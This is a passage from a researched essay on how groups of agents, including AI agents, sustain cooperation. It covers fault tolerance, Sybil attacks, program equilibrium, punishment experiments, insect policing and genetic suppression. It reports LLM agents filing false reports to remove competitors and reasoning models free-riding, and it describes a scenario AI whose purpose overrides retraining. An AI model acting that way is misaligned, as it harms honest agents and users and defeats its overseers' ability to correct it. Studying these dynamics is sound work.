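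The shock can change any number in the ring but not the rules the machines follow. A machine that never copies its neighbour's number keeps the turn forever. The machines must also never stop checking, because a machine that had stopped would not react to a later fault.

### Copies that fail together

A group of 10 members can tolerate 3 faults whatever their cause, but the chance of a fourth depends on how independently the members fail. Suppose each member gets 5% of decisions wrong. Four or more will be wrong about once in 1,000 decisions if they fail independently, but all 10 will be wrong once in 20 if they are copies of one program and always fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) calls it unsafe to assume independent failures when language models check one another's work, and proposes choosing checkers from different model families.

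Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much copies add. They had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation ρ between two copies' errors was about 0.7. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

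*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more could not raise that above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. One cause of the correlation seems to be preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour answers rated better than others. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version.

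These were small models, and the questions targeted common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models may agree simply because some questions are harder than others. But difficulty does not seem to explain all of the agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher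 on harder questions.

Experiments on groups of language models with malicious members give mixed results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups had to agree on a number, and the honest agents didn't care which. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse, mostly because the groups failed to finish. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems withstood up to six malicious agents out of seven. This is consistent with the limit of one third, which applies when members have only one another's messages to go on. A member that can check the arithmetic can ignore a malicious majority. Members can't check one another's private desires, so a society that adds up those desires has to rely on enough of its members being honest.

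### One actor posing as many

The count also fails if one actor can invent members. Ten honest members can tolerate four faulty newcomers, because the total of 14 is more than three times 4, but they can't tolerate five. On an open network, one person could create five false identities in minutes. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002. A registry that checks identities would stop it, but the registry would then be a trusted centre that decides who is a member.

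Bitcoin instead gives members influence in proportion to the computing power they contribute to maintaining its blockchain, a shared record of payments. False identities bring no extra influence because they add no computing power. In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), the economist Eric Budish worked out what this protection costs. Anyone can earn rewards by contributing computing power, so competition raises spending on it to about the value of the rewards. An attacker with slightly more power than everyone else combined can rewrite recent payments, and needs that power only while the attack lasts. The recurring rewards must therefore be large relative to what an attacker would gain from a single attack.

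Suppose the four agents in the pot game keep their accounts in such a record. An attacker could steal the 64 units of one round by outspending the honest members for two rounds. To deter this, the agents must spend at least 32 units on computing in every round. That leaves them with 32 units, which is less than the 40 they would have without any pot. The pot is worth running only if security costs less than 24 units a round, which in this example protects against thefts of up to 48.

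If an attacker could steal ten times as much, the payment in every round must also grow tenfold, even if nobody ever attacks. A court can protect many transactions at once because it punishes thieves after the event. Budish notes that an attack could cost more if it destroyed the value of the attacker's own equipment or coins, but that would also make the system an easy target for sabotage. Some newer blockchains restore punishment by confiscating a deposit from members caught cheating, but enough honest members must remain to carry it out. Basing influence on computing power or deposits also gives richer members more say, and a few large holders have ended up controlling some blockchain organisations.

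### Programs that read one another

A correct record of who should contribute does not make anybody contribute. If agents are programs, they may be able to bind themselves by showing one another their code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the pot game, everyone could submit this one:

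*If all the other programs are identical to this one, contribute. Otherwise, keep the units.*

If all four agents submit it, each gets 16. If one agent submits anything else, the other three programs keep their units, so that agent gets at most 10. Full contribution is now a Nash equilibrium even though the agents play only once.

Comparing texts is fragile, because a program with one extra space would count as different. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof search. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.

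If it is provable that both programs cooperate, each will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Both find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so it defects too. Critch has proved a version of the cooperation result for programs that have only limited time to search for proofs.

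Nobody can yet prove this kind of statement about a large neural network. The agents must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. An agent would gain 6 units in the pot game by showing one program and running another, so something outside the programs has to prevent this.

Programs can make a worse outcome just as stable. Suppose the common text instead has agent 1 keep its units and the other three contribute, and has everybody keep theirs if any program differs. Agent 1 then gets 22 and the others get 12 each, for a total of 58. None of the three will submit a different program, because that would leave it with 10. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least what it can secure by itself, which is 10 units here. This rules out exempting two agents, which would give them 18 each and the other two 8 each. The total can still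 be anywhere from 40 to 64, depending on which text the agents settle on.

### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, in *Get It in Writing* (2023), let learning agents write their own commitments. One agent proposes a contract that sets side payments based on what everyone does. If all the others accept, the payments happen automatically. The researchers prove that if the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which agents act sensibly at each stage maximises total welfare. In experiments, contracts also raised learning agents' total welfare in several social dilemmas, including Cleanup, the game with apples and a polluted river.

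The proposer wants the total to be as high as possible because it can keep almost all of the gain. In the pot game, it could offer a contract under which everyone contributes, anyone who doesn't pays a heavy charge, and each of the others pays the proposer slightly less than 6 units. The others accept because they each end up with just over 10. The total is 64, and the proposer gets nearly 34 of it.

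The theorem requires a contract that everyone affected can refuse. But if three of the four agents can make binding contracts among themselves, they may agree to act together on every issue from then on. That would turn a temporary majority into a permanent bloc, and so create the kind of super-agent that the LessWrong commenter wanted to do without.

In the experiments, the software that runs the game carries out the payments, and no agent can interfere with it. Outside a simulation, somebody has to carry them out, and the members may decide to build an enforcer to do it.

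### An enforcer that the members build together

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an enforcer of this kind. American and Chinese AI systems jointly design an AI called Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two sides. That purpose takes precedence over any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

Such an enforcer is a super-agent if it can hold both sides to the treaty even when both want to change it, no matter who built it. Their consent at the start may make it legitimate, but it still has to pass the commenter's test, which asks how the enforcer works and maintains its goal. If it preserves the treaty perfectly, it will also preserve any mistakes in it. If the two sides can dismiss it together, it is only a guardian. They can then correct mistakes in the treaty, but they could also agree to change it at everyone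 else's expense.

No intermediate level of power for the enforcer is safe if strengths simply add up in a conflict. Suppose that each of four members has a strength of 1 and the enforcer has strength *e*, which makes it a super-agent if *e* is more than 4. To protect one member from the other three, the enforcer and that member must together be stronger than the three, so 1 + *e* must be more than 3, and *e* more than 2. But if one member captures an enforcer that strong, the two of them can overpower the other three. If *e* is less than 2, no single member can rule the rest through the enforcer, but any three who join forces can overpower the fourth even if the enforcer defends it.

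## Punishment and reputation among equals

A society can also have its members punish one another instead of relying on a separate enforcer. Each member then needs only enough power to make breaking the rules unprofitable, not enough to overpower the rest.

### Threatening to stop

The simplest punishment is to stop cooperating, as in the earlier agreement under which one lapse in the pot game ends contributions for good. A lapse then brings an agent 22 units once and 10 in every later round, instead of 16 each time. With a discount factor of δ, contributing is at least as good when

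16/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (22 − 16)/(22 − 10) = 0.5. The discount factor also covers doubt about whether there will be a next round. An agent that cares fully about the future but sees only a 40% chance of another round will therefore lapse.

Adding members barely changes this requirement. With *n* members the threshold is (10 − 16/*n*)/(16 − 16/*n*), which never rises above 0.625. Accidents are a much bigger problem. If each member lapses by mistake in 1% of rounds, the first lapse comes after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four, and after fewer than two in a group of 100.

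The agents could instead keep their units for two rounds after a lapse and then cooperate again. An agent that lapses gains 6 units and then loses 6 in each of the two punishment rounds, so the threat works if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. No agent has a reason to cheat during the punishment, because keeping its units is then its best move anyway. This agreement passes both the incentive test and the recovery test. If each agent lapses by mistake in 1% of rounds, the four agents average about 62 of the possible 64 units. But a group of 100 would spend more than half its time punishing, because somebody would lapse in most cooperative rounds and each lapse punishes the whole group.

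### The same threats can hold a bad custom in place

Now suppose that agent 1 always keeps its units and the other three contribute, because cooperation would end if any of them ever failed to. Each of the three gets 12 units a round. One that failed to contribute would get 18 once and 10 from then on, so each keeps contributing if δ is at least 0.75. The total stays at 58, and the threats that could have sustained full contribution instead let agent 1 keep its units while the others contribute.

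This is an instance of the folk theorem. Under mild conditions, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each agent gets more than it can secure by itself. The total in the pot game can therefore settle almost anywhere between 40 and 64, as it could for Tennenholtz's programs.

If members can hurt one another directly, the total can fall even lower. Suppose any agent can pay 1 unit to destroy 3 of another agent's units, and the custom is that everybody throws away 5 units a round. If one agent refuses, the other three can destroy 9 of its units, so it does better to comply. If the agents also punish anyone who fails to punish, the custom can persist, and each agent ends the round with 5 units. Their total is 20, half of what they would have if they ignored one another.

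*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can stabilise a custom but doesn't select the one with the highest total welfare. A society that relies on punishment therefore needs some other way to find good customs and abandon bad ones.

### Who pays for punishing

Fining the offender spares the bystanders, but the agents who impose the fine must pay to do so. If destroying 3 units costs 1, they must spend more than 2 units to outweigh the 6 that an agent gains by lapsing. If they spend 3 and the offender goes back to contributing, each of the other three agents gains 4 units a round, whether or not it helped to pay. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers thus provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. Economists call this second-order free riding. The agents faced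 the same problem when one of them had to pay to block an exemption.

In a group of four, a member might punish out of self-interest, since it could give up all 3 units needed to deter a lapse and earn them back in one round. In a group of 100, a lapse gains the offender 9.84 units, so a punisher must give up about 4 units to deter it. The offender's contributions are worth only 0.16 units a round to each member, so a lone punisher would need 25 rounds to break even. Henrich and Boyd add that even where punishing benefits the punisher, it can spread only to a modest share of the population, because once a few members punish, the others can benefit without doing so.

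In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy called a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who sees an offence and lets it pass. He tested it in a simulation where 20 players could cheat and punish the cheats they noticed, and successful strategies spread. Ordinary punishment gave mixed results, but with the metanorm, a norm against cheating took hold in every run. José Galán and Luis Izquierdo later rebuilt the model and got the opposite result just by running it for longer. The metanorm requires members to know who punished whom as well as who cheated.

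A more robust reason for hope is that punishers lose nothing when nobody offends. If each of the four agents lapses in 1% of rounds and each of the others gives up 1 unit to punish every lapse, an agent loses about 0.03 units a round by punishing, compared with 6 by contributing. A slight taste for punishing could make up for the smaller loss. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use this asymmetry to explain how people might have come to punish strangers in large groups, although earlier models predicted they would not.

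A large shock turns the asymmetry against the punishers. If three of the four agents stop contributing at once, the remaining contributor ends the round with 4 units but would need 9 to deter all three. Peer punishment can therefore correct occasional lapses with few units and still fail the recovery test when most members lapse together.

### Strangers and neighbours

Members of a large society may rarely meet the same partner twice, so the victim of a cheat may never get the chance to punish it. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is possible even then. Under one of his arrangements, anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating all later partners, who then do the same. In a society of 100 that forms new pairs at random every round, one act of cheating would spread to nearly everybody within about ten rounds. A patient member won't cheat if it expects cheating to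 destroy the cooperation it benefits from. But accidental cheating spreads in the same way, so the society fails the recovery test.

Kandori's other arrangement gives each member a label that shows whether it has recently broken the rules. Partners punish a guilty member for a set time, then treat it as innocent again. Nobody has to know a partner's full history, and an accident does no lasting harm. But the society needs a way to keep the labels accurate, and labels can enforce a bad custom as well as a good one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes implicit social scoring by AI agents among the risks that could emerge without anyone intending them.

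The best evidence that such arrangements can last comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of villages that shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the long-lived cases, the people who watched for offences were users themselves or answered to the users. Watching could take almost no extra effort. Where farmers took water in turns, for example, the next farmer in line had a strong reason to make sure the one before stopped on time. Sanctions were graduated, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated offences, so a farmer who took extra water in one desperate week could accept a small penalty and remain a member.

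Ostrom's cases show that members can enforce rules day to day without an outside enforcer. Most were small communities with clear boundaries, whose members expected to live side by side for decades, and a government usually tolerated or recognised their right to make rules. Ostrom studied arrangements that had lasted, so her cases provide little evidence about how often such arrangements fail. Their survival also doesn't show that they maximised total welfare, since a village can preserve its canal for 500 years and still give too much water to the families who wrote the rules.

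### What people do when they can punish

The best-known laboratory experiment comparing groups with and without punishment is by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002). Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* describes a version in which each of four players received 20 money units and could put any number into a common pool. In one condition, players could then give up 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Contributions rose from round to round with this option and fell without it. Players changed partners between rounds, so punishers could not benefit if the people they had punished later contributed more. They punished anyway, and anger at free riders seems to have been the main reason.

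Higher contributions don't guarantee a higher total, because punishing destroys wealth. In the pot game, each unit contributed adds 0.6 to the total, while each unit spent on punishment removes 4, one from the punisher and three from the target. A unit of punishment therefore has to bring in about 6.7 extra units of contributions before the group breaks even. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues found that punishment in a repeated two-player game increased cooperation but not average earnings, and that the players who earned most tended not to use it. But when Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran a group game for 50 rounds instead of 10, punishment did raise earnings over the longer period. By then the threat of punishment was mostly enough to keep players contributing, and they seldom had to carry it out.

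In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 places around the world play the pot game with 20 tokens each instead of 10. Groups stayed together for 10 rounds with punishment and 10 without. A player could assign up to 10 deduction points to each other group member, and each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Nobody learned who had punished them.

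With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across places. Players everywhere punished people who gave less than they did, with little variation between places. But places differed greatly in how often players punished people who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and common in Muscat and Athens. Some groups of students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones, and in some places this cancelled the benefit of having punishment.

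Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not see who had punished them, so they may have targeted high contributors as the most likely punishers. Antisocial punishment destroyed tokens, and where it was common, low contributors hardly raised their contributions after being fined. They had little reason to contribute more if high contributors were fined too. Across the 16 places, the correlation between antisocial punishment and the increase in low contributors' contributions after a fine was −0.87.

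Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Peer punishment worked best among people who already lived under a fairly reliable central enforcer, which weakens the case that it can replace one. The evidence is only a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it doesn't show whether living under good courts leads people to punish fairly or whether fair-minded people build such courts. Still, different groups playing with the same rules and payoffs ended up with very different totals.

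### Language models with the power to punish

Language models have their own tendencies in these games. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which models decide how much to take from a shared resource. Smaller models consistently used it up, even when their intentions were good, but the agents had no way to give up some of their own gains to punish one another.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each of the 15 rounds, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Full cooperation earned each agent 52 tokens a round, and universal free riding earned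 each 40. The instructions did not say what the agents should aim for.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

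Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, mostly cooperated less than ordinary models. One o1-mini agent explained, correctly for a single round, that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because nobody in its group could sanction it. The group of o3-mini agents with high reasoning effort contributed far more than the o1-mini group, but still did worse than it would have if every agent had free-ridden. It also had a higher ratio of punishment to reward than any other group of models.

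All the models preferred rewards to punishment, unlike the people. Here a reward moved a token from one agent to another and left the total unchanged, while a punishment destroyed 4 tokens. But a society that relies on rewards has to keep giving them for as long as its members cooperate, while a believable threat of punishment uses no resources until somebody stops cooperating.

The comparison between types of model is fairly weak. Every reasoning model came from OpenAI, and two configurations, including o3-mini with high effort, had only one run because of the cost. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games in early 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since. Their results are good evidence that reasoning skill doesn't guarantee cooperation, but not that it generally reduces cooperation.

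### Reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when members can have their rivals thrown out. They built three environments, each with written norms adapted from real policies:

- In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products. In each round, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and each agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
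- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose between them. The winner gets 1 point. The norms forbid harmful or inaccurate answers.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish at the start. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round and earns a point for each one. The remaining fish breed, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

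Any agent could report another for breaking the norms. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by further training a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They prompted the others to win at all costs. Two stronger versions of the prompt hinted at abusing the reports or openly told the agents to do so.

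In the simplest mechanism, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The bad agents with the extra training broke the norms more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that they did this to remove competitors. As a result, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, but in the chatbot environment the instructions to all agents put improving their leaderboard position and reporting opponents in the same sentence, which may have suggested the idea.

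In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offences. Another agent's overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so a selfish agent gains by reporting the true offender. In the other two environments, removing an honest competitor is as useful as removing a dishonest one. Peer reporting therefore works better when members share a resource than when they compete for a fixed prize. However, agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

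### A reputation that falls faster each time

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. In Checked, a small language model examines the reported agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. This protects some honest agents, but reporters still face no penalty for false reports. Backfire removes the reporter if the model rejects the report, so one honest mistake can get an agent removed.

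The other two mechanisms give each agent a reputation. In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*),

which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the checker looks into the case once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after a rejected report it needs support from others. The weakness is that two confirmed reports make up for each rejected one, so an agent can go on making one false report in three indefinitely.

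EscRepVote makes every further false report more expensive. The reputation becomes

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Under EscRepVote, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. An agent making 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote and keep its reputation at 2/3 or above, but only 9 under EscRepVote. EscRepVote's penalties resemble the graduated sanctions in the villages Ostrom studied, since they are small for early offences and much larger for later ones.

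Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms in 12 settings, one for each combination of the three environments and the four kinds of bad agent. Their score measures how well a mechanism removes agents that break the norms while sparing those that don't. A score of 1 means the mechanism does no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it ranked first or second |
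|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

EscRepVote had the best worst case, which matters most to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. Backfire did better when the prompt encouraged abuse, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. In the one setting where EscRepVote came third, it scored 3.25, behind scores of 3.26 and 3.38.

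Such rankings are somewhat noisy. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with half as many random seeds to test its penalty, its score in one social media setting was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The false reports look more robust, since a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much the same way after the same training.

Over a longer period, the escalating penalty would also silence honest members, because the formula penalises mistakes and lies equally and the penalties never expire. An honest agent whose reports turn out wrong one time in 20 would have a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation. A society meant to last would have to let old mistakes expire, as Kandori's labels do, but bad agents could then wait for their offences to expire too.

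Bad agents can also work together. Two agents that have each made one false report have a reputation of 1/3 each, so together they can still trigger a check on a rival. The rival is then safe only if the checker gets the case right. An actor that can create new identities doesn't need a partner, because every new identity starts at 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their mathematical analysis leaves out coordinated attacks and agents that adapt their behaviour to their current reputation.

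The study is about reliable reporting more than self-government, because a platform checks the reports and removes agents. The platform is a super-agent, since all the agents together could not stop it. The members could check the reports themselves, but half of them are bad, which is too many for Byzantine agreement without signatures. Even with signatures, the bad half could vote for false verdicts. Removal may also fail to deter a very strong member, since it deters only those who lose by it.

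The norms also don't represent total welfare. In the social media environment the agents compete for at most 64 votes a round, and in the chatbot environment they compete for one point per pair, so honest behaviour can hardly raise the sum of their rewards. Deceptive advertisements would harm users, whose losses aren't counted in any agent's reward. Better behaviour could raise the total substantially only in the fishery, and even there the score measures which agents the platform removed, not how many fish the agents caught.

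## Policing and shared fate in organisms and insect colonies

Ye and Steinhardt's agents relied on a platform to check reports and remove offenders. A human body has no such platform. The brain directs the body's movements but cannot stop a tumour from growing, yet trillions of cells with no knowledge of the body can work together for decades. In a honeybee colony, thousands of workers could lay their own eggs but almost never do.

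Biologists use the number of copies to measure what a part could gain at the expense of the whole. A gene gains from something if it leaves more copies of itself in later generations as a result. The argument doesn't require genes or cells to want anything.

### The parliament of genes

An ordinary gene has an even chance of getting into each of an animal's offspring, so it can leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring. A selfish gene gets into more than half of them. In some fruit flies, a gene on the X chromosome kills the sperm that carry a Y, so the male fathers mostly daughters, all of whom carry his X. But he also produces less sperm, and once females are common in the population, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter. Both effects also reduce the number of copies left by the genes on his other chromosomes, which don't get into a larger share of his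 offspring.

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that these other genes would evolve to suppress the selfish one, and would usually succeed because there are far more of them. He called the genome a "parliament of genes", in which a few genes benefit from distorting a trait at the expense of the rest.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this idea into a model. When an animal has one copy of a distorting gene, the gene gets into a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of half. The distortion costs the animal a fraction *c* of its offspring. A rare distorting gene spreads if

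*c* < *t*(1 − *c*),

which means that it gains more from its unfair share than it loses through the animal's lower output. A gene elsewhere in the genome can suppress the distortion, which costs the animal a fraction *s* of its offspring. This suppressor spreads if *s* < *c*.

Suppose that suppressing a distorting gene reduces an animal's offspring by 10%. In one version of the model, a distorting gene that gets into 55% of the offspring reduces their number by 5%. Suppressing it would lose more offspring than it saves, so every animal ends up with the gene and has 5% fewer offspring. A gene that gets into 80% of the offspring reduces their number by 30%, so a suppressor spreads. The distorting gene then no longer gets into extra offspring, and its carriers still lose some to suppression, so it dies out and the trait returns to its best value. Weak distorting genes also tend to evolve into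 stronger ones, because a variant that gets into more offspring can displace the original. Many therefore become strong enough for suppressors to spread against them.

In the pot game, none of the three losers would give up 5 units to block an exemption through which each lost only 4. A suppressor gene avoids this problem because it depends on the same offspring as the rest of the animal's genes. If it prevents a 30% loss of offspring, it prevents the same loss of its own copies, and genes in unprotected animals get no immediate benefit from the suppression.

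Suppression fails when the distortion is weak or the suppressor is expensive, and it also works badly against a large cabal. If distorting genes and suppressors are equally likely to arise at any given place in the genome, the average distortion over time is about

*d* × θ/(1 − θ),

where *d* is the distortion that one unsuppressed gene causes and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. In women, the genes that would profit from an excess of daughters make up about 4% of the genome, which gives an average distortion of about 4% of *d*. A cabal with half the genome would keep the trait fully distorted on this formula. (The formula assumes that distorting genes appear one at a time. In large cabals several may act at once, and the result can then be higher or lower.)

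Observations of fruit flies fit the model well. Most species with an X-linked gene of this kind also have suppressors, and in *Drosophila simulans* the populations with more distortion have more suppression. Crosses between species can separate suppressors from the genes they suppress, and the offspring then show distortions that had been hidden. It is less certain that suppression reduces an organism's fitness only slightly. Scott and West infer this partly from one well-studied suppressor, which destroys the distorting gene's RNA before the cell can use it.

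A distorting gene in effect changes the rule of even inheritance in its own favour. A genome that suppresses such a gene therefore passes a version of the rule-change test, which none of the mechanisms in the earlier sections clearly did. The genome can suppress it because few genes would gain from the distortion and almost no gene can leave the body with its gains.

### Workers that eat one another's eggs

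The fates of bees in a colony are much less closely tied than those of genes in a body. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Her son carries half of her genes, while the queen's son, her brother, carries a quarter of them on average. She would therefore leave more copies of her genes by replacing the queen's sons with her own.

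Whether she also gains when her sisters lay eggs depends on how many males the queen mated with. Suppose *k* unrelated males each fathered the same number of workers. Half of a worker's genes come from the queen, and a sister has each of these with probability 1/2. The other half come from the worker's father. A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes on all of it, so a sister with the same father has all of those genes, and a sister with a different father has none. Two workers have the same father with probability 1/*k*. On average, a sister therefore carries a fraction

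*r* = 1/4 + 1/(2*k*)

of a worker's genes. A sister's son carries half of that, or 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), which is less than the 1/4 in a queen's son if *k* is greater than 2. A worker then leaves more copies if she eats her sisters' eggs and the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Francis Ratnieks formalised this theory in 1988, and a year later he and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers do eat one another's eggs.

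| Fathers | Worker's genes in a sister | In a sister's son | In the queen's son | Workers expected to lay without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 54% |

The last column comes from *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008), which assumes that a worker who lays eggs does no other work. As more workers lay, each gets a smaller share of the colony's sons and the colony raises fewer young, until one more worker would gain nothing by starting to lay. In a large colony, this happens when a fraction (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of the workers are laying.

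Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so without policing more than half of the workers should lay eggs. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% do. Policing appears to remove nearly all of the serious conflict that kinship alone would leave among the workers.

*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee. In species where nestmates killed more of the workers' eggs, fewer workers laid any. Species with more closely related workers had fewer workers laying in colonies without a queen, as kinship alone would predict, but more in colonies with one. Ten species are a small sample, and losing a queen changes more in a colony than the amount of policing. But the drop from 40% to at most 0.1% within a single species is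 hard to explain without policing.

The evidence for the theory about fathers is more mixed. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. But an earlier analysis of 50 species found no such effect. Workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, such as the European hornet, perhaps because a colony raises more young when its workers keep working. So a worker can have reason to police even when *k* is 1 or 2.

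Policing also depends on which members control the means of breaking the rules. Honeybee workers decide how much food each larva gets, and only about 0.01% of female larvae become queens. Theory predicts that about 56% would if the larvae could choose. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, so the workers cannot ration their food. Theory predicts that 20% of these females should become queens, and up to 20% do, although the colony needs only one or two a year. The workers kill the surplus queens, but by then the colony has used food to raise them and lost the work they would otherwise have done.

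Some workers escape policing. Cape honeybee workers can lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them.

### Cells with a common origin

Nearly all the cells in a human body carry the same genes, because they descend from one fertilised egg. When relatedness, *r*, is 1, the formula for laying workers gives zero layers. The formula was derived for insects, but the same logic applies to cells, since a gene in a muscle cell leaves as many copies through the body's eggs or sperm as it could if the muscle cell itself reproduced. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) concludes that the first multicellular organisms arose without conflict, because they were small groups of genetically identical cells with the same evolutionary interests. Conflict came later, when bodies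 had grown more complex.

Conflict between a body's cells comes from mutation. Cells can make copying errors whenever they divide, so a large body does not stay genetically uniform. Starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage. A mutation in a skin cell dies with the body, while a mutation in an egg cell passes to every cell of the new body, where it has no unmutated neighbours to exploit and any harm it does falls on the whole body. Fair division of reproduction also helps. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome normally have an even chance of being included, so a gene has little way to spread except by helping the body to reproduce.

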